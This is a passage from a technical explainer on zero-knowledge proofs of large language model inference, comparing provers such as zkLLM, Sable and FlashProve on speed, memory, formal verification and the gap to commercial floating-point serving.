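Proving a large model takes more work per token than proving a small one. Multiplying the tokens proved per second by the number of weights each token uses roughly adjusts for this. zkLLM proved 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds, or 2.55 tokens per second, and multiplying that by the model's 13 billion weights gives about 33 billion.

| System and model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Tokens per second × weights used |
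|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch, Llama-3 8B | One CPU core | 0.007 | 0.05 billion |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 (if 32 tokens) | 16-core CPU | 1.5 | 0.2 billion |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | CPU server | 2.9 | 0.4 billion |
| zkLLM, OPT-125M | A100 | 28 | 3.5 billion |
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | A100 | 2.55 | 33 billion |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B, one 4,096-token sequence | RTX PRO 6000 | 48 | 160 billion |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, one 16,384-token sequence | RTX PRO 6000 | 41 | 1.3 trillion |
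| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B, one 16,000-token sequence | H100 | 53 | 1.6 trillion |

By this measure, the best result on a single GPU rose about fiftyfold between 2024 and August 2026. This is only a rough indication of how much proof methods improved, because the gain also reflects a newer, faster chip (the H100 rather than the A100), different arithmetic and possibly a different level of security.

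The measure can be very inaccurate even for a single prover. zkLLM scores ten times higher on a 13-billion-weight model than on a 125-million-weight one, because the GPU processes large matrices more efficiently. DeepProve's low score is therefore partly due to the small model it proved, as well as its use of ordinary processors.

The measure also doesn't account for the length of the text. Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the length. For this reason, Sable took 1.57 times as long for one 16,384-token sequence as for four of 4,096.

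Parameter count is also misleading for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights for each token. Sable proved 4,096 tokens from it in 85 seconds, only slightly less than the 92.5 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all its weights for every token. Solberg explains that the times are close because the prover still has to bind all 30.5 billion weights, and because using fewer weights per token doesn't reduce the attention computation.

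### Which step takes the most time

Xia and colleagues broke down the proving time of six systems by step. They compared each step's share of the total because the systems differ too much in security and arithmetic for a fair comparison of total times.

| Prover and task | Input | Largest cost | Share of proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-weight model | 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments | 36% |
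| zkLLM, same layer | 2,048 tokens | Computing the witness | 44% |
| VeriLoRA, fine-tuning step, 7 billion weights | 64 tokens | Opening commitments | 47% |
| VeriLoRA, same step | 2,048 tokens | Lookups | At least 27% |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 64 to 1,024 tokens | Lookups and the sumcheck inside them | 45–63% |
| Expander, one transformer block | Fixed | Sumcheck | 80–85% |
| ZKTorch, one feed-forward block | Fixed | Committing | 56% |

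ZKTorch is a compiler that uses KZG commitments. The sixth system, VeriDP, proves privacy-preserving training of small networks and spends almost nothing on commitments.

With longer inputs, more of the proving work goes to intermediate values and less to the fixed weights. In zkLLM, the share of work spent opening commitments fell to 26% at 2,048 tokens. Similarly, in an earlier version of Sable that Solberg profiled, the steps that prove softmax took about 13% of the main proving stage at 4,096 tokens and 30% at 16,384. Opening commitments faster would therefore help most with short inputs, while a faster proof of attention would help most with long ones.

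With a 64-token prompt, DeepProve's witness share also rose as answers got longer, from 6% for 32 tokens to 18% for 512.

Nearly all provers for large language models run on GPUs, which AI companies already own. Specialised hardware has so far been designed for other uses. Of the twenty accelerator designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, nine mainly speed up either elliptic-curve sums or the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, whereas large-model provers rely more on sumcheck and lookups. None of the twenty was built around lookups, and only three had reported tests on neural networks, all of which were image classifiers.

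### How memory limits what can be proved

A proof that doesn't fit in memory fails rather than just taking longer. Xia and colleagues found that a fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens needed at least 45 gigabytes of GPU memory, so it didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte card but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. DeepProve failed on the smaller card even with a 270-million-weight model, because committing to the model's large vocabulary table took too much memory. DeepProve couldn't prove a 7-billion-weight model in any configuration the researchers tried, partly because of a software fault that also appeared without a GPU.

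Proving a whole answer at once makes the memory problem worse because one proof has to cover the entire text. DeepProve needed 254 gigabytes of main memory to prove a 512-token answer to a 64-token prompt. Gailly and colleagues can divide a proof among several machines, which lowers the memory each machine needs and raises the best speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

Sable holds only one layer's witness at a time, so its peak GPU memory doesn't rise with more layers of the same size, but it does rise with longer texts. On a 96-gigabyte GPU, the 16,384-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B used 72 gigabytes of GPU memory and 175 gigabytes of main memory. Solberg's tests of a 32,000-token sequence and a batch of eight 4,096-token sequences both ran out of GPU memory, though they used only four layers of the model.

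## How does FlashProve prove answers from a 400-billion-parameter model?

FlashProve proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, on a single H100 GPU. Even rounded to four bits each, the weights fill 232 GB, almost three times the GPU's memory. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the FlashProve prototype with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Unlike Sable, FlashProve is designed to hide the weights.

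Only one earlier system, VerInf, had proved runs of this model. According to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of FlashProve's technical report, VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine. The proof was 93.6 GB, and checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores. FlashProve's proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports that FlashProve proves runs 5,500 times faster, which is roughly the ratio of the two published rates. Some of that gain comes from running FlashProve on an H100, which is much faster than a DGX Spark, and the two tests didn't prove quite the same task.

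### Committing once

FlashProve works in two phases. In the offline phase, the provider makes a hash-based commitment to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes on one H100 and produces a file of about 2.15 GB, which the provider keeps. Each customer downloads about 6.5 MB once, including the commitment and two supporting proofs.

FlashProve's cryptography uses only hashes. Its security depends on the hash function BLAKE2 instead of elliptic curves, so it should withstand quantum computers. Razzaq describes it as an interactive oracle proof, a protocol in which the prover sends long tables and the verifier samples them at a few random places instead of reading them in full. Hashes fix the contents of the tables and replace the verifier's questions. 杨 says one FlashProve proof includes about 2,000 sumchecks. Starknet, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses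 proofs of the same family.

### Proving after the answer has gone out

The online phase follows the "predict, then prove" order. The provider's ordinary servers answer first. Separate hardware later runs the integer version of the model on the complete record of the exchange and generates the proof.

Waiting until the reply is finished saves a lot of time because the prover can cover the prompt and reply in a single pass, as DeepProve does. As in prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt, all the tokens are already available, so the GPU can process them together in large matrix products. This is much faster than generating a reply one token at a time.

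However, the proof comes too late to stop a bad answer. If an attacker has taken over the server, the customer may read and act on a malicious reply minutes before the check fails. The proof also can't undo a leak if the attacker used the reply to smuggle out secrets.

### Proving one expert in 128

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through the highest-scoring one. The token also goes through one shared expert. As a result, about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights act on any given token.

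FlashProve records only the calculations of the experts that ran. For a request of 1,024 tokens, it records 1,024 expert passes in each layer that has routed experts. A simple circuit that ran every expert and threw away the unused results would record 131,072 per layer.

Leaving out the other experts would let a dishonest prover send tokens to the wrong expert. All the weights would still match the commitment, but the calculation would no longer be the model's. FlashProve therefore also proves that the router chose correctly. To see how a proof can do this, suppose four experts have scores of 3, 9, 2 and 5. The second should win, and the prover can show that it did by proving that 9 − 3, 9 − 2 and 9 − 5 are all small non-negative numbers. A prover who picked the fourth expert would have to prove the same about 5 − 9, but that equals −4, which wraps around to a huge number and fails the range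 check.

The proof keeps the router's choices secret, along with the weights and intermediate values, because the choices depend on the weights and would leak information about them. It doesn't hide the architecture.

Recording fewer calculations doesn't shrink the commitment, which still has to cover all 400 billion weights. The same problem was one reason Sable saved so little time on Qwen3-30B-A3B. FlashProve spends less time on the commitment per request by proving many requests together.

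### Streaming the weights and sharing the work

The provider keeps the 232 GB of weights in the computer's main memory. The prover needs about 290 GB of this memory in total. It copies one segment of the model at a time to the GPU, does the calculations and cryptographic encoding for that segment, and frees the space for the next. Because the GPU never holds the whole model, 80 GB of GPU memory is enough.

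A batch can contain up to 64 requests from different customers. The GPU runs some steps of their proofs in parallel, and the whole batch shares one set of random spot checks on the committed weights. Each customer still gets a separate proof.

Razzaq gives these speeds from the performance guide in FlashProve's code repository. The time for 64 requests follows from the speed:

| Requests in the batch | Time for the batch | Tokens per second |
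|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 58 s | 17.4 |
| 24 | 221–226 s | 111.2 |
| 64 | About 530 s | 123.3 |

These times roughly fit a model in which each batch takes a fixed amount of time plus an equal amount for each request. The first two rows put the fixed time at about 51 seconds and the time per request at about 7. The model then predicts 510 seconds for 64 requests, which is close to the actual time. Nearly nine-tenths of the time needed for a lone request therefore goes to work that a batch could share, probably because the prover has to process all the weights whether the batch contains one request or 24.

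By the same formula, proving speed would not exceed about 143 tokens per second however large the batch, so larger batches would add little. According to the guide, batches of 64 are also unreliable on 80 GB cards. The figure of about 110 tokens per second in most reports is for batches of 24.

Multiplying tokens per second by the number of weights used per token gives a rough measure of speed, the same one used for earlier systems. FlashProve scores about 1.9 trillion, compared with 1.6 trillion for Attestable and 1.3 trillion for Sable. However, FlashProve's requests are much shorter than the 16,000-token sequences used with the other two, so it had far less attention computation to prove. The three systems are probably about equally fast, and FlashProve's larger advance is in the size of the model it can handle while keeping the weights hidden.

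### Why a commitment wears out

One commitment is good for about 16 million requests, because its random numbers can hide the weights for only a limited number of openings.

For example, suppose the secret weight is 5, and the prover hides it in the line 5 + 3X, where 3 is a random number. The prover never reveals the value at X = 0, which is the weight. At X = 2 the line's value is 11, and anyone who sees only this learns nothing about the weight, because every possible weight has some slope that also gives 11. If the prover also reveals that the value at X = 4 is 17, anyone can use the two points to work out the line and find the weight. A curve with a thousand random coefficients can keep the weight hidden when a thousand points are revealed, but not when an unlimited number are.

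One FlashProve commitment allows 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests if each batch holds 24. A provider who proved each request separately could prove only 688,127 requests under the same commitment.

One H100 running continuously would take nearly five years to use up a commitment, while a thousand would take under two days. The provider can then make a new one, which takes another 39 minutes. But its new random numbers make it look nothing like the old one, so the provider would also have to prove that both contain the same weights. A provider who ignored the limit would risk exposing its weights, but would find it no easier to prove a false answer to customers.

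### Checking a proof

Checking a proof needs no GPU and takes about 21 seconds on one processor thread or 17 seconds on 24 threads. The extra threads help so little because most of the work evidently has to happen in sequence. Checking many proofs should therefore be faster with one proof per thread. If the threads didn't slow each other down, a 24-thread machine could check 1,000 proofs in about 15 minutes, compared with nearly six hours on a single thread.

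### One output token or the whole reply?

In FlashProve's main test, each request filled a window of 1,024 tokens, and each proof checked a single output token, the one directly after the prompt. The proof showed that this token had the highest score of all the tokens the committed model could have chosen there. The other tokens in the window were input. A batch of 24 proofs therefore checked 24 output tokens, which took 223 seconds. News reports give a speed of about 110 tokens per second, but that figure includes the input tokens, so it isn't the speed at which FlashProve proves replies.

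In a second test, each proof checked every token of the reply rather than just one, and proving took no measurable extra time, according to 智东西's account of the technical report. This makes sense because the single pass already covers every position, and the prover only has to add a comparison of the scores at the end. FlashProve reached about 39.1 tokens per second, counting only the reply tokens it checked. If the batches were the same as in the main test, the replies averaged about 360 tokens.

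If a proof covers only the first token, a provider or an attacker could change everything after it. A customer who wants to know that the committed model wrote the reply needs the version that checks every token, so 39.1 tokens per second is the better guide to speed.

One use Anthropic proposes is for a developer to prove, before releasing a software patch, that a particular model spent at least a million tokens searching the patch for vulnerabilities and found none. At FlashProve's speed of 39.1 reply tokens per second, the proofs would take about seven hours on one H100. However, the model would have to examine the patch through thousands of separate short requests, because FlashProve can't yet prove longer ones.

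### What "70 to 95 times" compares

Anthropic reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model's prefill stage normally in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. The researchers ran Llama 4 Maverick in vLLM on eight H100s, with weights in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and divided the GPU time among the eight. Proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as much GPU time as their prefill in vLLM. At the heaviest load they tested, where vLLM was more efficient, the ratio was about 94.

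In absolute terms, FlashProve uses about 9.3 seconds of GPU time per request and vLLM about 0.13.

This is a demanding baseline because prefill takes less GPU time per token than writing a reply. The ratio would be lower for a request that consisted mostly of output. But the ratio leaves out the prover's 24 processor cores and large main memory. The two measurements also used different versions of the model, since FlashProve proved an integer model made from 4-bit weights.

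Proving without batches would be much more expensive. At 58 seconds per request, the ratio to the same baseline would be about 450.

Still, these ratios are low for a cryptographic proof. Rothblum cites the cryptographer Justin Thaler's estimate that proving a computation with the best zkVMs takes ten thousand to a million times as much work as performing it. A zkVM is a prover that accepts any ordinary computer program, whereas FlashProve handles only one kind of model.

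### The stated limits

A prompt and its reply can total at most 1,024 tokens, or about two pages of text. Leading models have context windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

The test also used an integer model converted from 4-bit weights that a third party had published, not the model that Meta released. In one example from Anthropic, the floating-point model that a company would serve gives a cooking time of 7 minutes, and the integer model gives 8. A provider who had honestly served the 7-minute answer couldn't prove it, and the customer would see the same failed check that tampering produces.

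FlashProve also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. If a service picks tokens partly at random, its replies will usually contain some lower-scoring tokens, which FlashProve can't prove.

Constantin quotes Anthropic as calling the work "intermediate progress", and Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it. The next section covers the gap between these tests and the models companies serve. FlashProve-Next, a system by a different author, tries to close part of that gap.

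### Machine-checked proofs of the protocol

杨 credits Claude, Anthropic's model, with a large share of FlashProve's writing, coding, testing and review, including a 114-page paper on the protocol and a 23-page technical report. People found it hard to audit the choices Claude had made, and a cryptographic design can contain a subtle flaw that no test reveals. The team therefore had the main security guarantees proved in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

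The Lean proofs cover soundness, zero knowledge and completeness (the verifier accepts an honest proof except in very rare cases). The soundness theorem is the strong kind, which requires the prover to hold the committed weights.

Lean files make up about 95% of the repository, nearly 400 MB of text. Lean checks the reasoning, so people only have to read the theorems and the definitions they depend on. 杨 reports that human experts set only six top-level security statements, which he calls axioms, and left the long derivations between them to AI.

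A wrong theorem statement would do more damage than a wrong derivation, because Lean checks only the derivation. Suppose someone wrote the soundness theorem to say that an accepted proof implies the existence of some weights that produce the answer, but forgot to require that those weights open the commitment. Lean would accept a correct proof of this theorem, even though the theorem would be worthless to a customer. The repository includes an interactive visualiser to help people inspect the statements.

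### Two verifiers and three descriptions

The repository contains two programs for checking proofs. The C++ program is for everyday use and takes 17 seconds. The other is written in Lean and runs slowly, but Lean has verified that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem.

The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. This is good evidence that they accept the same proofs, but the C++ verifier could still accept an untested forgery that the slow one would reject. A customer with a lot at stake, or a third party settling a dispute, could run the slow verifier as well.

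Anthropic warns of a wider gap between FlashProve's three forms, which Pogorelec lists as the protocol in the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs. The team doesn't promise that they match. AI wrote the fast GPU and CPU code from the Lean description, and nobody has proved that the code is equivalent to that description. The prover has no formal checks, so people have to audit it in the traditional way.

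These gaps put different parties at risk. A fault in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false answer, so customers depend mainly on the verifier. The provider depends on the prover to keep its weights secret. If the prover reused a random number that should be fresh each time, every proof would still pass, but someone who collected enough of them might be able to work out some of the weights.

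Batching leaves another gap in the provider's protection, because the machine-checked proof of zero knowledge so far covers only requests proved one at a time. The full formal guarantee therefore applies to the mode that runs at 17 tokens per second, but not to the batched mode that reaches 111. This doesn't mean that batches leak anything, but a developer whose weights are worth billions of dollars would probably want the guarantee extended before publishing millions of batched proofs.

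### Succinct's experiment with VEIL

Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's creators, had tried a similar approach at Succinct, a company that develops proof systems. Succinct announced VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to proof systems built from hashes and multilinear polynomials, the kind used in sumcheck. It makes the prover only about 3% slower. If that figure holds for provers of language models, a system such as Sable, which lacks zero knowledge, could add it to hide the weights without slowing the prover much.

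VEIL's security depended on thirty pages of new arguments that other cryptographers hadn't yet reviewed. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude to formalize the main theorems in Lean as an additional check. He considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but no substitute for thorough peer review. Lean can't check whether the assumptions are reasonable, or whether "zero knowledge" as the paper defines it gives the protection users expect.

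## How far are these proofs from the models that companies serve?

FlashProve proves that short replies came from an integer copy of an open model. The copy always picks its highest-scoring token. Companies serve floating-point models that usually pick tokens partly at random, often reason at length before they answer, and call tools. The table compares the best public demonstrations with an ordinary commercial service.

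| Part of the gap | Demonstrated | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 70–95 times the GPU time of reading the prompt | The ordinary run only |
| Length | 1,024 tokens with 400 billion weights, about 16,000 with about 32 billion | Up to a million tokens or more |
| Size | 400 billion weights | Several terabytes of weights |
| Arithmetic | Whole numbers, at least for matrix products | Floating point |
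| Choice of token | Highest score (FlashProve), or random with a seed from the customer (Sable) | Usually random |
| Hidden text | None | System prompts and reasoning |
| Tools | None | Often many calls in one task |

### Overhead and size

To prove every request, a provider would need roughly 70 to 95 GPUs for each one that now processes prompts, a step called prefill. Proving one request in a hundred would add about 70% to 95% to the GPU time spent on prefill. The percentage increase in total GPU time would be smaller, because these ratios leave out the time spent generating replies.

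Size is probably an easier problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* puts the weights of the most powerful models at multiple terabytes, compared with 232 GB for FlashProve's. At four bits per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights, five times as many as Llama 4 Maverick, would need about 1.2 terabytes of main memory, which a large server can hold. Committing to the weights would take a little over three hours. FlashProve's batch times suggest about 51 seconds of fixed work per batch plus 7 seconds per request. If the larger model still used 17 billion weights per token and only the fixed part grew fivefold, each request in a batch of 24 would take about 18 seconds of GPU time instead of 9. If it also used five times as many weights per token, each request would take about 46 seconds.

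### What a proved benchmark would cost

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions on 57 subjects. Suppose each question fills FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens. With the speed and proof size that Pogorelec reports, the sums are

14,042 × 1,024 tokens ÷ 110 tokens per second ≈ 130,700 seconds ≈ 36 GPU-hours

14,042 × 18.78 MB ≈ 264 GB of proofs

14,042 × 17 seconds ≈ 66 hours of checking

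The speed of 110 tokens per second counts input tokens, which is appropriate because each answer is a single letter and the proof only has to check that one token. A verifier with 24 processor threads could check 24 proofs at once, at 21 seconds each, and finish in under three and a half hours.

At an assumed $3 per H100-hour, the proofs would cost about $110. Running the questions without proofs would take about half a GPU-hour, or $1.50. For a model of this size, cost is no longer much of an obstacle to proving a multiple-choice score. The 1,024-token window is a tighter constraint. Evaluators often put five solved examples before each MMLU question, and in subjects with long reading passages the examples alone can exceed the window. A model that reasons before it answers could also exceed it.

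A benchmark of 500 agent tasks might take the model many steps and about a million tokens per task. The table shows figures for such a benchmark, assuming the speed stays the same and each proof covers 1,024 tokens.

| | MMLU | 500 agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14.4 million | 500 million |
| Proving time on one H100 | 36 hours | 1,260 hours |
| Price at $3 per GPU-hour | $110 | $3,800 |
| Size of the proofs | 264 GB | 9.2 TB |
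| Checking one proof at a time | 66 hours | 2,300 hours |
| Checking 24 at a time | 3.4 hours | 119 hours |

No one can produce this proof today at any price, although a company could easily afford $3,800. Each token an agent writes can depend on every earlier token in the run. If a prover split the run into separate windows of 1,024 tokens, each proof would show only what the model does when it is given nothing from before that window. The real agent had the earlier tokens too, so its next token would often be different and the proof would fail.

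A future prover could connect the windows. A model stores numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The prover could commit to these numbers at the end of one window and prove that the next window uses the same ones. But attention would then take much more work. In a layer that compares every token with all earlier ones, a window of 1,024 tokens requires about 525,000 comparisons. A million tokens across connected windows would require about 500 billion, nearly a thousand times as many as the same text cut into separate windows.

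If attention accounts for 1% of proving time at 1,024 tokens, the whole proof would take about eleven times as long per token at a million tokens, and the 500 tasks would need around 13,600 GPU-hours, or $41,000. Models in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens would need fewer GPU-hours. Memory use would grow too, and Sable has already run out of memory at 32,000 tokens.

Some agent runs are far longer than a million tokens. SiliconANGLE reports that when Anthropic's model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, several dozen agents wrote 6 billion tokens in 11 days. At FlashProve's speed of 39.1 checked reply tokens per second, proving that output would take about 42,600 GPU-hours. About 160 H100s could do this in the same 11 days for roughly $128,000, if there were no context limit and the text the agents read added no proving time.

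### Why floating-point results vary

Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. With whole numbers the answer is 258 in either order. GPUs usually keep running totals in 32 bits, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

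*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces what determines the order of additions. Part of it is set by the chip. On an A100, a tensor core (the circuit that multiplies matrices) adds eight products to a running total in one step. Software splits larger sums into pieces, and how it splits them depends partly on the shape of the matrices. That shape depends on how many requests the server is processing together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers when the service is busy.

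Most of this variation isn't random. Cankaya got results identical to the last bit when the GPU type, the software, the number format, the way the model was split across GPUs and the number of requests in the batch stayed the same. The content of the other requests never affected the results. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped affecting the processing of the prompt, though it could still affect the generation of the reply. Major updates to the software libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. The only random results came from a routine for certain compressed weights, in which parallel parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

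Customers don't see these conditions, so the service looks random to them. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial APIs give varying replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its highest-scoring token.

Agents are affected more because one different token can lead to a different tool call, which changes everything that follows. *Quantization's 75% Output Divergence Threatens LLM Trust* (Voss, 2026) describes a paper by Aditi Patodiya on prefix caching, where a server saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for later requests. In tasks with tools, caching made outputs diverge 36.2% of the time, and 75% of the time when the model had 4-bit weights. Turning the cache off made the outputs identical again, but the server then has to repeat the work.

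If two honest runs of a served model give different replies to the same prompt, an integer version of the model with fixed rules can match at most one of them. The provider first has to make the service itself repeatable, because better rounding in the integer version can't solve this.

### What it takes to make a service repeatable

Providers can use programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 report minimal overhead for theirs, and negligible overhead when the model is writing a reply. Even a 20% loss is small compared with a proving overhead of 70 to 95 times.

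A repeatable floating-point model still differs from the integer model, and a proof of its exact arithmetic would have to reproduce every rounding step. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces those steps on an ordinary processor. Before an A100's tensor core adds its products, it shifts them to line up with the largest one and cuts off whatever falls outside a 26-bit window. A proof would need range checks for those shifts and cuts throughout the model. The chip also uses its own approximations of functions such as the exponential, so Cankaya recorded its output for every possible 32-bit input. The resulting 4 GB table has about 4.3 billion entries, while zkLLM's softmax tables have 65,536 rows each.

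A provider could avoid the problem by serving the integer model, so that customers get exactly the answers the provider can prove. But it would have to give up the floating-point software it has optimised for speed, and test the integer model's quality on everything customers use it for. Xia and colleagues' research agenda includes number formats that suit both proofs and chips.

### Small average errors, many failed proofs

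Converting a model to integers does little harm to its average quality. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy for DeepProve, and in zkLLM the perplexity of LLaMA-2-13B rose by about 0.1%. The conversion affects close decisions more. The integer graders in *VRMaaS* disagreed with the original graders on up to 6.5% of comparisons.

A benchmark proof is about the model's average score. It covers the answers given by the integer version of the model, so rounding can't make it fail, but readers have to assume that the served model would score about the same.

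For a reply that a customer has already received, every token has to match. If the two versions choose the same token with probability 1 − e at each position, and mismatches are independent, the chance that a reply of n tokens matches completely is

(1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of a mismatch at each token, is 0.1%, a reply of 100 tokens matches 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Checking the finished text in one pass keeps an early mismatch from changing later tokens, but a single mismatch still makes the proof fail. In practice, mismatches cluster where two tokens have almost equal scores, so some replies are much more likely to match than others. *FlashProve-Next* also identifies long sequences as a case where the integer and floating-point versions diverge.

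Random sampling creates more chances for a mismatch. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the server draws a random number between 0 and 1. A draw below 0.5 selects the first token, one between 0.5 and 0.8 the second, and a higher one the third. If rounding moves the 0.8 boundary to 0.799, one draw in a thousand selects a different token, even though no two tokens are tied. A server that always picks the most probable token would choose the first one with or without this rounding.

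The proof must also cover the sampling rule. Many services sample only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.95. Proving this directly would require sorting the model's entire vocabulary at every position. *FlashProve-Next* avoids the sort by grouping tokens into buckets of 32, but its first version doesn't let customers choose their sampling settings, which most APIs allow.

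### What a missing proof gives away

If customers get used to honest providers failing to prove a third of their replies, a dishonest provider can swap models on some requests and blame the missing proofs on the arithmetic.

A missing proof also reveals something about the weights. Zero knowledge limits what someone can learn from a proof, but whether the provider can produce one depends on the model's hidden intermediate values. A failure suggests that two tokens had nearly equal scores at some position in the reply, which the text of the reply doesn't show.

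*FlashProve-Next* argues that any failure rate above zero lets an attacker tell two possible models apart after enough queries. For example, suppose an attacker knows that the secret weights are one of two sets, and that both give the same replies to a certain kind of prompt. Proofs for these prompts fail 1 time in 1,000 with the first set and never with the second. If the provider uses the first set, the attacker has a 63% chance of seeing a failure within 1,000 prompts and a 95% chance within 3,000.

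The provider could hide these failures by also refusing to prove a random 1% of replies. The attacker would then have to distinguish a failure rate of 1.1% from 1%, which takes tens of thousands of prompts instead of a few thousand. This slows the attack but doesn't stop it, and it gives dishonest providers another excuse for not proving a reply.

This argument shows that the service as a whole can leak information even if every proof it sends is perfectly zero-knowledge. It doesn't show that anyone could steal a model this way, because telling two known candidates apart is much easier than reconstructing billions of unknown weights. A developer who wants the full guarantee has to make honest failures extremely rare. *FlashProve-Next* aims for at most one failure in about a million replies, even when customers write prompts designed to cause failures. It also requires that a proof's size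 and arrival time not depend on secrets, since either could leak information in the same way.

### Hidden prompts, hidden reasoning and tools

In the basic claim, the customer knows the whole input x and the whole output y. A commercial service often adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the customer doesn't see, and hides some or all of the model's reasoning. If s is the system prompt and r the reasoning, the claim becomes:

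> Given A, x, y and commitments to W and s, the prover knows W, s and r such that running A with W on s and x produces r followed by y.

The provider can keep s and r secret by making them part of the witness. It has to commit to s beforehand. Otherwise, it could have a cheap model write the answer, set s to a secret prompt that tells the advertised model to repeat that answer, and still produce a valid proof.

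Hidden reasoning makes proofs longer. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, the prover has to cover 21 times as many tokens as the customer reads. Some services show a summary of the reasoning, written by another model. That model would need its own commitment and proof. *FlashProve-Next* leaves such summaries out of its first version, along with compaction, in which another model condenses an agent's history to make room in the context window.

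When an agent searches the web or runs a program, the result becomes part of the model's input. A proof can show how the model responded to that result, but not that the search engine or program returned it. Customers who run the tools themselves can check the results against their own records, but if the provider runs the tools, the customer needs other evidence, such as a signature from the website. When a run has many steps, the proofs also have to show that each step starts from the history the previous step produced, so that the provider can't drop or replace a step. With dozens of agents, someone also has to check that the messages each agent received from other agents match the ones those agents sent.

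### Two readings of the trend

The computation these proofs require has fallen steeply. In batches of 24, FlashProve needs about 43 times less GPU time per token than zkLLM did in 2024, even though its model uses more weights per token. Part of the gain comes from a faster chip, but none comes from weaker security, since 智东西 reports that the tests aimed for 128-bit security. Earlier in 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) still described the overhead of existing proof systems as prohibitive, at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights.

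Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described this progress at a workshop in May 2026. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the progress makes real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. Another 43-fold drop relative to ordinary inference over the next two years would bring FlashProve's overhead down to about two. That seems optimistic, because some past gains came from changes that developers can make only once, such as replacing 256-bit numbers with much smaller ones. But provers can still improve, because they have only recently begun to use the GPU's tensor cores, as Xia and colleagues note.

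Progress on length looks much worse. zkLLM proved passes over 2,048 tokens in 2024, and FlashProve handles 1,024. Attestable and Sable reached about 16,000, eight times zkLLM's length, but with much smaller models. FlashProve's own test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was released with a context window of a million tokens, about a thousand times what FlashProve can prove. Over the same two years, it became common for models to reason before answering, and agents began to work for days. A proof of 1,024 tokens therefore covers a smaller share of what people use models for than it would have in 2024.

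Heavier use doesn't by itself make proving slower relative to ordinary inference, because the computation needed for both grows together. Longer contexts can, because attention may take more proving time relative to its running time than the rest of the model does. A faster prover wouldn't fix the mismatch between the integer arithmetic used in proofs and the floating-point arithmetic used in served models. Companies would have to serve integer models, or provers would have to handle ordinary floating-point rounding, as *FlashProve-Next* tries to do.

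## Can proving a random sample make the cost bearable?

FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times the GPU time of reading a prompt because it proves every step of the run. A provider could instead prove a small random sample. It would first commit to the complete record, such as all of a model's answers to a benchmark or all the intermediate results behind one reply. The parts to prove would be chosen at random only after that commitment.

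The sample should be chosen after the provider commits, because a provider that knew the selection in advance could compute those parts honestly and cheat on the rest. A fixed selection rule has the same weakness. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which describes a system for checking selected layers of a language model, notes that a provider who knows the rule also knows which layers will go unchecked. The system therefore adds a random choice, made after the provider publishes its commitment.

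### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction f of the record is false. One random check misses the false part with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching the cheat is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

Take a benchmark on which 1% of the published answers didn't come from the committed model. To catch this with 99% probability, the verifier needs 0.99^k = 0.01, which gives

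k = ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458

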